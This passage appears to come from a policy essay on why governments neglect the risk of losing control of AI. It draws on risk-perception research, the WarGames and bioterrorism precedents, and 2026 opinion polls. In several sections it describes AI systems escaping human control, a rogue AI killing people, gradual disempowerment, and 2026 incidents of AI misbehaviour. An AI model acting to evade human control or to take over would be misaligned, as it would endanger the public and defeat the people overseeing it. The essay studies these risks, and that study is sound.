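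The anthrax attack, which killed five people, helped to secure funding for defences against a smallpox attack, which no terrorist had carried out but which might kill a million. In fiscal 2002 the CDC planned to spend $512 million on smallpox vaccine and $645 million on stockpiling all other drugs and vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*. Smallpox spreads from person to person, whereas anthrax normally does not.

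It could be reasonable to worry more about bioterrorism after the anthrax letters, which showed that somebody with dangerous anthrax was willing to use it. An official who had doubted this should have changed their mind. But the letters were much weaker evidence about whether terrorists could get smallpox and start an epidemic. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who had access to anthrax that most terrorists would struggle to obtain. An official who treated the letters as a small version of a smallpox attack was judging the risk of smallpox from a very different event.

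### A film and the first directive on computer security

Cyberattack policy has an even better-known story about fiction. On 4 June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. As Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory*, Reagan described the plot four days later at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. After fifteen months of memos and working groups, in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting computer systems.

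Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had given part of Vessey's answer 16 years earlier. In 1967 he warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the military research network that grew into the internet, asked his superiors not to burden his team with security. Years later, two screenwriters who were unsure of their plot went to see Ware, who told them that officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left the military's computer open to outside connections. A president then heard, through their film *WarGames*, the warning that had failed to persuade the network's builders.

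Still, the government knew about the problem before the film. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes how the Ford administration told the NSA in September 1976 to help protect private communications from Soviet interception. The directive that Reagan signed, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), instructs agencies to continue work begun under an earlier directive, PD-24. It gives foreign spying as the main reason for acting and says that foreign nations were already using the technology for breaking in extensively. Vessey could answer within a week because a Pentagon official who had once worked at the NSA already knew about the problem.

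Real hackers were also active at the time. A group of young computer enthusiasts in Milwaukee, who called themselves the 414s, were breaking into systems for fun. Kalat's *Nervous System* begins their story at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory on 9 May 1983, almost four weeks before Reagan saw the film. When Congress took up computer crime, members could think of both the real teenagers and the fictional one. Committees watched clips from *WarGames*, according to the lawyer Kevin Bankston in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*. Congress passed its first law against hacking in 1984.

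The vivid example may also have drawn attention to the wrong people. A House subcommittee that held hearings in autumn 1983 complained that the media kept focusing on hackers. In its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1984), the subcommittee judged that the greatest threat came from employees authorized to use the computers.

*WarGames* probably brought computer security to the president's attention sooner than staff could have alone, but the effect faded. Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers and took much of that power away. After that, Kaplan writes, the issue disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. It returned after a series of real intrusions during Clinton's presidency, when senior officials were shocked by a danger their predecessors had already written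 a policy about.

### Real intrusions and an imagined Pearl Harbor

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine, in the first attack to disrupt much of the internet. The Morris worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers on a network of about 60,000 and disrupted most major US research centres. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) found no permanent damage, but warned that with a few changes the program could have destroyed or exposed sensitive data on a large scale.

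After the worm, agencies set up emergency response centres, and GAO recommended that somebody take responsibility for security across the whole internet. There was nothing like the sixfold jump in biodefence spending. The worm had mostly wasted computer and staff time, so officials who remembered it had little reason to fear the next one. A precedent doesn't seem to be enough to produce a large response if it was only a nuisance.

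In 1997 the Defense Department tried to show how much damage a worse attack could do by running Eligible Receiver, a secret exercise that combined computer attacks with mock terrorist strikes and hostage-taking, according to History News Network's *1990s US Cyber Exercise Included Mock Terror Strikes and Hostage Simulations*. The largest growth in spending came after Robert Gates, the defense secretary, created Cyber Command in 2009. Kaplan reports that its yearly budget rose from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in three years. By then foreign governments were regularly breaking into American networks. The United States was also attacking other countries' networks, so some of the money was spent to exploit an opportunity rather than out of fear.

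Officials also compared the threat of cyberattack to Pearl Harbor, Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the phrase through American debate from 1991 to 2016. Its meaning stayed much the same: a sudden computer attack with catastrophic physical effects. They concluded that government officials did most to spread the idea and that journalists repeated it uncritically. The officials often offered little evidence and were vague about who would attack. In 2012, according to CyberScoop, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which hackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals.

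An analogy like this makes up for the lack of a precedent. Few Americans could picture an attack on a railway's control software, but nearly all knew about Pearl Harbor and the lesson it was supposed to teach, that the country must not let its guard down. They could apply the fear and the lesson from 1941 to a kind of attack that had never happened.

Policymakers also expected a cyberattack to resemble Pearl Harbor, which was a mistake. In 2016 Russian hackers stole and leaked emails to influence a presidential election, with no explosions or derailed trains. Lawson and Middleton note that many people have since blamed the fixation on Pearl Harbor for focusing the country on the wrong threat. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) similarly argues that such language distracts from more practical work on security. That criticism is easier to make in hindsight,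 because a government that had prepared for leaked emails and then lost its power grid would have faced the opposite complaint.

Neither bioterrorism nor cyberattack has yet happened in the form officials fear most. No terrorist has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon, and nobody has done so with a computer. Gomez and Villar (2018), in *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, point out that the image of a cyber Pearl Harbor kept its appeal even though offensive cyber operations had had only limited success over the previous decade. Attacks that kill thousands are as unprecedented in these two fields as loss of control is in AI, but smaller attacks have happened, and officials can treat them as previews.

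### How a picture can do the work of a memory

In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "simulation heuristic" for their earlier idea that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) had already tested whether imagining an outcome is enough to change people's estimates. During the 1976 American presidential campaign, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won the election or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although the students had learned nothing new about either candidate.

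Earlier researchers had found that explaining how an event might happen makes it seem more likely, and thought this was because people found the causes they came up with persuasive. Carroll's simpler explanation was that an event comes to mind more easily once people have imagined it. Later experiments got similar results when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested, and sometimes imagining an event also changed what people did afterwards.

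Imagination also affects how people judge rare events. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence but who claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when the wording made it easy to imagine other people who would also match.

The effect can reverse when something is hard to picture. Students who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague symptoms, such as a malfunctioning nervous system, thought themselves less likely to catch it. Asking a minister to imagine gradual disempowerment without offering a concrete story could likewise make it seem less likely.

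These results make it plausible that *The Cobra Event* or Dark Winter raised officials' estimates of the likelihood of an attack, but they don't show that either did. Carroll's students were judging an election that either candidate had a good chance of winning, and they gave their estimates soon after imagining the result. A president has months to forget a thriller he has read, and his staff can tell him that the virus wouldn't work.

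### Films and scenarios about AI

AI policy has its own version of the *WarGames* story. In the summer or autumn of 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press quoted Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

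Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried, and the dates support this. By the time the film opened in July 2023, Vice President Harris had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House in May, and Biden had met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. The order listed evading human control among the dangers of powerful models, but one of its most concrete steps was screening synthetic DNA, which is unrelated to the Entity.

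Vice President Vance's example was a written forecast, *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and then escape human control. In one of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone. In May 2025, Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

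*AI 2027* describes the intermediate steps that people find hard to imagine, so it should make loss of control seem more likely. Perhaps it did for Vance, but he didn't say how likely he thought it was before or after reading. He had already worried about falling behind China before the scenario came out. If it changed his beliefs, the change had no obvious effect on government policy. The administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, included research on controlling AI systems but mostly aimed to speed up development.

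Stories like these are weak evidence that fiction causes policy, because reporters look for a film or book after a president has acted and don't write about the ones that led to nothing. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans at Camp David, told MEL Magazine that the couple showed films on Friday and Saturday nights. That adds up to hundreds of films over eight years, of which historians of computer security remember only *WarGames*. Weinberg agreed that Reagan had kept thinking about it, but denied that films changed Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union.

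The people who tell these stories have motives too. Screenwriters like to hear that they changed history, and an aide who mentions Tom Cruise gets more press coverage for an executive order. Officials also choose what they read, or friends choose for them. The biologist who recommended *The Cobra Event* to Clinton could have told him about the danger without it, so even a complete record of Clinton's reading couldn't separate the novel's effect from the biologist's.

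## Does dread lead to neglect or to alarm?

A film about a rogue AI can make a disaster easier to picture, and it can also frighten people. If officials act on what frightens them but still neglect the risk of losing control of AI, that risk must not frighten them much. Yet research on how people feel about dangerous technologies suggests that it should frighten them a great deal.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

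In the 1970s many people objected more strongly to nuclear power than to cars, although cars killed far more people. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) wanted to find out what people cared about besides the number of deaths. In *How safe is safe enough?*, they asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants judged how likely each was to kill people, and others judged how much it benefited society. All of them said how much safer each would have to be before they found it acceptable, then rated each on nine traits, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how well scientists understand it.

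Psychologists call this approach the psychometric paradigm. It relies on a statistical method called factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that could account for many overlapping ratings. The nine ratings did overlap. For example, people tended to dread the hazards that they thought were most likely to be fatal. Two scores accounted for most of the pattern:

rating of a hazard on a trait ≈ (a × dread score) + (b × unknown score)

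The weights a and b measure how closely the trait is tied to each score. Every hazard gets one pair of scores, so researchers can plot it as a point on a map.

Dread risk is the group of traits that make a hazard frightening. The 1978 study found that these traits included being catastrophic, being fatal and causing gut-level fear, and later studies added being uncontrollable and involuntary. Unknown risk is the group of traits that make a hazard unfamiliar: it is new, people can't observe it, its effects are delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it well.

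Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans in 2013 and again found these two factors. The table shows some of the average ratings. Participants rated each trait from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more of it. For overall risk, they gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion.

| Hazard | Involuntary | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed | Overall risk |
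|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 64 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 50 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 56 |
| Food colouring | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 17 |

Nuclear power scored high on every component of dread. Food colouring was the least understood of the four hazards, but hardly anyone feared it, so unfamiliarity alone does not make a hazard frightening. People saw smoking and driving as fairly risky but did not dread them much, probably because everyone knows they kill people.

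Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) has the best-known version of the map, with 81 hazards. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste are in the corner where both scores are high. Bicycles and home swimming pools are near the opposite corner. Microwave ovens, then fairly new, were unfamiliar but not dreaded. Slovic found that dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce the risk.

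The last part of this chain, from fear to a demand for action, looks less secure than it did in 1987. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people in 2013 ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order as people had in 1978. In the original study, the riskier people thought a hazard was, the more they wanted to reduce the risk, with a correlation of 0.66 or 0.75 depending on the group. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, but on average they found the current risk from them about acceptable.

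This study was small, and some of the answers were odd. One group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, although participants thought it less than half as risky as handguns. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that people who fear something will want the government to do more about it.

### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

Slovic also noticed that the reaction to an accident often has little to do with how many people it kills. A train crash can kill dozens with little effect on how people see railways, because they already know how trains fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an uproar if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. It killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger public opposition, and cost the whole nuclear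 industry a great deal of money.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain how an event that experts consider minor can have large effects. In their framework, journalists, campaigners and government agencies pass on news of an accident, and each can make it seem more or less serious than it was. The framework covers so many influences that it is better at describing a reaction afterwards than at predicting one.

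Alarm after a small accident can be reasonable. By Laplace's rule, an accident in the year after 30 quiet ones would almost double the estimated yearly chance of another, from 3.1% to 6.1%. One more train crash after thousands of others would hardly change the estimate. People therefore have good reason to learn more from an accident when they have little other evidence about the technology.

If Slovic was right, people should react strongly when an AI system gets out of control, even if it does little damage. The incidents of 2026 tested this prediction.

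### Where loss of control falls on the map

A sudden loss of control over an AI system has nearly every trait that makes a hazard frightening. It could kill huge numbers of people at once. Most of the victims would have had no say in building the system, and no amount of personal skill or care would protect them. The hazard is also new and poorly understood by scientists. It would sit near reactor accidents and radioactive waste on the map, so according to the theory, people will fear it and demand strict regulation. If officials share the public's fears, or want to please frightened voters, we would expect them to do more about loss of control than about most other dangers.

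Gradual disempowerment looks different because it is voluntary and delayed, and may never kill many people at once. In these respects it resembles smoking, which participants in the 2013 study thought likely to be fatal but did not greatly dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that whether a risk was voluntary contributed more to dread than it had in 1978. The theory therefore predicts alarm about a sudden loss of control and much less concern about a gradual one.

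These positions are guesses based on the traits of each danger, because nobody in either study rated AI. Newer research on AI has tended to ask how worried people are, without asking them to rate the traits that might explain it. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as a typical example of a hazard that is new and hard to control. But the data they analysed, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults, did not include ratings of dread. They used nine questions about the risks and benefits of AI to sort people into four groups:

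- "Concerned Pragmatists", 42.8%;
- "Extreme Alarm", 29.1%;
- "Moderate Skeptics", 17.5%;
- "AI Ambivalent", 10.6%.

People who were more concerned about AI also thought that speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads were more serious. Drunk driving has little in common with AI, so some of the alarm about AI probably comes from people's general outlook rather than from AI's traits. Slovic's map hides these differences between people because it averages everyone's ratings of each hazard.

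### What Americans said in 2026

Polls support the prediction of alarm. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organization, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Of those adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

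The people in this poll distinguished between goals, although people will often agree that almost anything is important when agreeing requires nothing of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. President Trump gave China as the reason for not slowing down.

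A poll earlier that month addressed loss of control more directly. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Later in September, 73% told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

Other surveys that year found broad support for regulation:

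- Between February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all agreed.
- In August, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Half said they were worried about AI. The share who were angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

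This mood seems to predate the summer's incidents of AI systems misbehaving. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% already held that view in February, almost the same share as in September. The comparison is imperfect because Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did. People who say AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of jobs, schools or electricity bills.

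Loss of control does frighten the American public, so a lack of public fear can't explain why the government neglects it. A lack of fear among officials still might, if they are less afraid than the people who elect them. A lack of public fear might also explain the neglect of gradual disempowerment, since none of these polls asked whether people would voluntarily hand over too many decisions. For a sudden loss of control, any explanation based on fear has to account for why widespread public fear has led to so little action.

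### Fear without a picture

One possible reason is that people tell pollsters they are worried but feel very little, because they have no clear picture of what would happen. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They point out that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. As evidence, they cite internet searches for "AI extinction", which stayed extremely low after the warnings of 2023, when leading researchers signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

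People do, however, have pictures of a sudden loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*, but argue that these films make the danger seem like fantasy. That could be true, but nuclear war had also been the subject of fantastical films, and they accept that the television film *The Day After* changed public opinion about it in 1983. They explain this exception by saying that the audience already knew about Hiroshima, and that many older viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

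A picture may be most frightening when it builds on something that really happened. That would explain why *Cyber Pearl Harbor* was such a persuasive phrase, but the idea is hard to test because almost any successful film can be linked to some real event.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other psychological explanations. People may underestimate how quickly AI could improve, because they are bad at judging exponential growth. They may also avoid the subject because it reminds them of their own death. The second explanation doesn't fit the search data well, since the story that finally made people look up AI regulation was about the death of a child.

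The lack of a vivid image better explains why policymakers neglect gradual disempowerment. No famous film shows a finance ministry slowly losing the ability to write its own budget, and such a film would be hard to make engaging.

### Neglecting probability and growing numb to numbers

A second possible reason is that fear doesn't increase with the size of the danger. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) presents evidence that strong emotion makes people ignore the odds, including an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked some people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

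| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. When the threat was an electric shock, they paid less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one. Sunstein concluded that after a terrorist attack, the public would demand expensive protection against even very unlikely attacks.

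Probability neglect therefore can't explain why officials do too little about AI, unless the thought of human extinction doesn't frighten them.

Numbness to large numbers pushes people toward neglect rather than alarm. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. In effect, people valued each life at about $1,100 in the first case and $100 in the second.

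Extinction is an extreme case of the same problem. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted to prevent human extinction. By default, though, they did not think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most people but left the rest able to recover. Some philosophers think extinction is far worse, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. It is hard to say whether respondents were numb or disagreed with those philosophers.

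Probability neglect can explain overreaction and numbness can explain inaction, so someone using them carelessly could explain any policy. But the two effects are consistent if we assume that people respond to how an outcome makes them feel, and that this feeling depends little on either the odds or the number of victims. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a terrorist attack that would kill 10,000 people and a 1% chance of an AI takeover that would kill 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is 5,000 in the first case and 80 million in the second, 16,000 times as many. Someone who goes by feeling might find the two about equally bad.

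That would count as neglect of the AI takeover, measured by expected harm. But it predicts roughly equal concern about the two dangers, and governments have done more about biological weapons than about loss of control, so something else must explain the difference. The calculation also depends on the 1% chance of a takeover. An official who thought the chance was one in a trillion would expect 0.008 deaths and could ignore the takeover without bias.

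### Worry and priority

A third possible reason is that people can be sincerely worried about something and still care more about other things. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, two of whose staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI came low on their list of important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Around the same time, various polls found that about 60% of people were concerned about loss of control. These results are compatible, because the polls measured concern after raising the subject of AI, while the survey compared AI with other problems.

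Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 people different arguments for doing something about AI. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work in advocacy and communications and wanted arguments for campaigns, so they tested what might move people to act. An argument can do badly on that test even if people believe it. The test also came before the AI incidents of 2026, which might have made warnings about loss of control sound less remote.

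Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing, as some critics claim. For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), they ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. All groups were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

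The experiments don't show how long the extra concern lasts, because people answered soon after reading the headlines, and a few headlines are a weak substitute for months of news. But the results are evidence against the idea that people shut out any mention of extinction. Together with the message test, they suggest that warnings can persuade people that loss of control is a serious risk without making it a higher priority for them. If the public does neglect this risk, it does so mainly by ranking it low, and much less by not believing in it.

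For their report on the September poll, Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He said people relate to *Terminator*, in which, as he put it, the robots came back and killed everybody, but his own main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. The poll found about as much support for protecting workers as for keeping AI under human control. By October, AI had become prominent in several major election races because of data centres.

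## Does a harm need a culprit to get a response?

People can worry about a danger and still demand little action if they have nobody to be angry with. After a bioterrorist attack, they would have the attackers to be angry with. If an AI system escaped human control and caused a disaster, people might blame the system, the company that built it or nobody, depending on how they understood the event.

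### Gilbert's four features of a threat

In 2006 an editor at the Los Angeles Times asked the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert why people weren't more alarmed about global warming. The editor pointed out that people do care about the future, since they give up smoking and save for retirement. Gilbert replied with an essay for the newspaper, which also appeared online in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks:

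- The threat is intentional. Human survival has long depended on knowing what other people want and plan, so people pay close attention to it.
- The threat is immoral. Insult and disgust make people act, but no society has a moral rule about the chemistry of the atmosphere.
- The threat is imminent. Animals have been dodging nearby dangers for hundreds of millions of years, while planning for distant ones is a recent ability that still works poorly.
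- The threat is sudden. People put up with slow changes, such as worsening traffic in Los Angeles, that they would reject if they happened in a day.

Gilbert's main example of the first feature was that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000. He also thought that if lightning had brought two planes down on a New York skyscraper, few people would remember the date.

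Gilbert was making an argument, not reporting a study, and he wrote that the answers came to him quickly once the editor had asked. Like Sunstein's comparison of the same two dangers, his argument can't show which features matter. Covid-19 counts against the idea that a threat needs a culprit, because in 2020 governments closed schools and borders over a virus that few of them thought anyone had released on purpose. But the pandemic was imminent and sudden, so it fits a looser version of the theory in which a threat needs only some of the features. That version is harder to refute because nearly every threat has at least one of them.

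### Harm seems greater when somebody intended it

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the Princeton University psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested the role of intention by comparing people's reactions to harms that differed only in whether somebody had meant to cause them.

In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made the bad investment deliberately, to make them work harder, and others read that it had simply failed. The employees lost the same amount in both versions. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, those who read that the harm was intentional rated it 39% higher.

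Ames and Fiske also asked people to estimate the cost of a water shortage in dollars. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the average estimate was within about $100 of the true total when the cause was a drought, but about $2,200 too high when a man had diverted the water on purpose. Scientific American describes the comparison as an accidental diversion instead of a drought. If it was a drought, which has no human cause, people might have reacted to a person's involvement and not to his intentions. The experiment with the executive avoids this problem, since he caused the loss in both versions.

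People still exaggerated intended harms when Ames and Fiske gave them incentives to be accurate, so they probably weren't just using a high number to express disapproval. Ames and Fiske attributed the exaggeration to a desire to blame someone, and this desire statistically accounted for the whole effect of intention. Researchers usually infer the desire from other answers, such as how much blame people think someone deserves, so it could be hard to distinguish from the judgement it is supposed to explain. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske therefore developed more direct measures, adapted from research on animals.

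Professional experience with blame doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a control group rated how harmful various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intentional actions as more severe than accidental ones, although both kinds covered the same range of harm. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who agreed with the control group about intentional harms but rated accidental ones as less severe. They may have been used to excusing accidents, which the law usually punishes less than intentional harms.

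Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers might spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, and too little on problems such as malnutrition and global warming, because harm looks bigger when it is intended. This extrapolates far from a few small experiments, in which participants judged harm that had already happened. A government has to decide which harms to prevent, and that also depends on how likely each one is.

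A government can also have good reasons to respond more strongly to an attack than to an accident that did the same damage. An attacker who succeeds may try again and, unlike a drought, may look for the weakest defence. Punishment might deter the next attacker too. The experiments show that people misjudge the size of an intended harm, but a government that spends more on responding to attacks isn't necessarily making that mistake.

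### Preventing deaths from terrorism and from natural disasters

In a 2009 study, the economist W. Kip Viscusi tried to measure how much more people care about preventing deaths from terrorism than deaths from natural disasters. A nationally representative sample of Americans made a series of choices between reducing traffic deaths and reducing deaths from either terrorism or natural disasters, so traffic deaths served as a common yardstick.

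Vanderbilt Law School reported that survey respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as much as preventing a natural-disaster death. Even those who faced little risk from terrorism themselves put a much higher value on preventing it. Viscusi noted that the Department of Homeland Security put more emphasis on terrorism than on natural disasters, in line with these preferences.

The result for traffic fits the culprit theory less well. Drivers rarely mean to kill anyone, but people valued preventing traffic deaths about as much as preventing terrorism deaths. Traffic is a greater personal risk to most people than terrorism, so self-interest may have raised the value they put on preventing traffic deaths as much as intention raised it for terrorism deaths. The survey can't separate the two effects.

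Viscusi's own explanations didn't rely on intention. He thought people dreaded terrorism and saw it as an involuntary risk outside their control. He also thought respondents had limited sympathy for disaster victims because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insurance or government aid will cover the losses. Someone who builds a house on a hurricane-prone coast, for example, has partly chosen the danger. If he was right, some of the gap comes from people caring less about victims they hold responsible for their own losses, rather than caring more about victims of terrorism.

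Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They began with the value per statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $65 to cut their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $6.5 million, which was about the average of the best available estimates. Many of those estimates came from workplace risks. Robinson and colleagues suggested that the right value for terrorism might be twice as high because terrorism is more dreaded and ambiguous, and less controllable and voluntary, all traits that a harm can have without a culprit.

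Another survey, which Newswise summarized, compared international terrorism with mass shootings. Respondents consistently put a higher value on reducing the risk of mass shootings. Both harms have culprits who intend to kill, so something besides intention must explain the difference.

The evidence is therefore good that intention makes a harm look worse, but weaker that it explains what people want their government to do.

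### Who would be to blame for a loss of control?

Misuse always has a culprit, such as a terrorist or a hostile state. Chin classes chemical and biological misuse as an intentional harm by humans, in which a malicious actor uses a capable model, with a direct path from the model to the harm. Loss of control could happen in several ways, and people would blame somebody for some of them. The table uses Gilbert's features to compare three versions of loss of control with misuse.

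| Feature | Misuse | Rogue AI system | Reckless company | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes | If people think AI can intend harm | Takes the risk knowingly but doesn't want the harm | No |
| Immoral | Yes | Perhaps | If it puts profit before safety | Hardly |
| Imminent | Criminals already use AI | In dispute | In dispute | Probably not |
| Sudden | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |

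If people picture a rogue AI system as an agent that will hurt people to get what it wants, Gilbert's theory predicts a response almost as strong as the one to terrorism. The theory can therefore explain why governments would neglect this danger only if officials don't see the system as an agent. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software might regard an escape as a malfunction, more like a power cut than an attack.

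People could also see an AI system as an agent without seeing it as an enemy. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested how humanlike design affects trust and perceived risk, using an online experiment with 1,256 people that varied the design of an AI system supporting financial decisions. Overall, people who found the system more humanlike had more trust in its competence and more emotional trust in it, which made following its advice seem less risky. But to people who knew a lot about finance, a more humanlike system seemed riskier.

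Earlier findings that Reani and colleagues review are mixed too. In one study, putting human eyes on gambling machines made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. In a banking study, perceived risk didn't rise or fall steadily as the AI looked more human.

A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner might therefore make loss of control harder to take seriously, because people would imagine a helpful assistant instead of an attacker. If the gambling result carried over to AI, officials who felt in charge would also worry less than citizens who didn't. But participants in these studies were judging the risk of a bad investment or a lost bet, so the results are weak evidence about how people would react to an AI system that escaped human control.

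A reckless company would be easier to blame. It probably wouldn't intend a disaster, but it might have known about the danger and carried on. In Ames and Fiske's experiment, people judged the executive's failed investment less harmful when he hadn't meant to hurt anyone, so the theory predicts a weaker response to a careless company than to a terrorist. The response should be stronger if people decide the company risked their lives to make money, because that would break a moral rule. They would probably want to punish the company or restrict what it could build.

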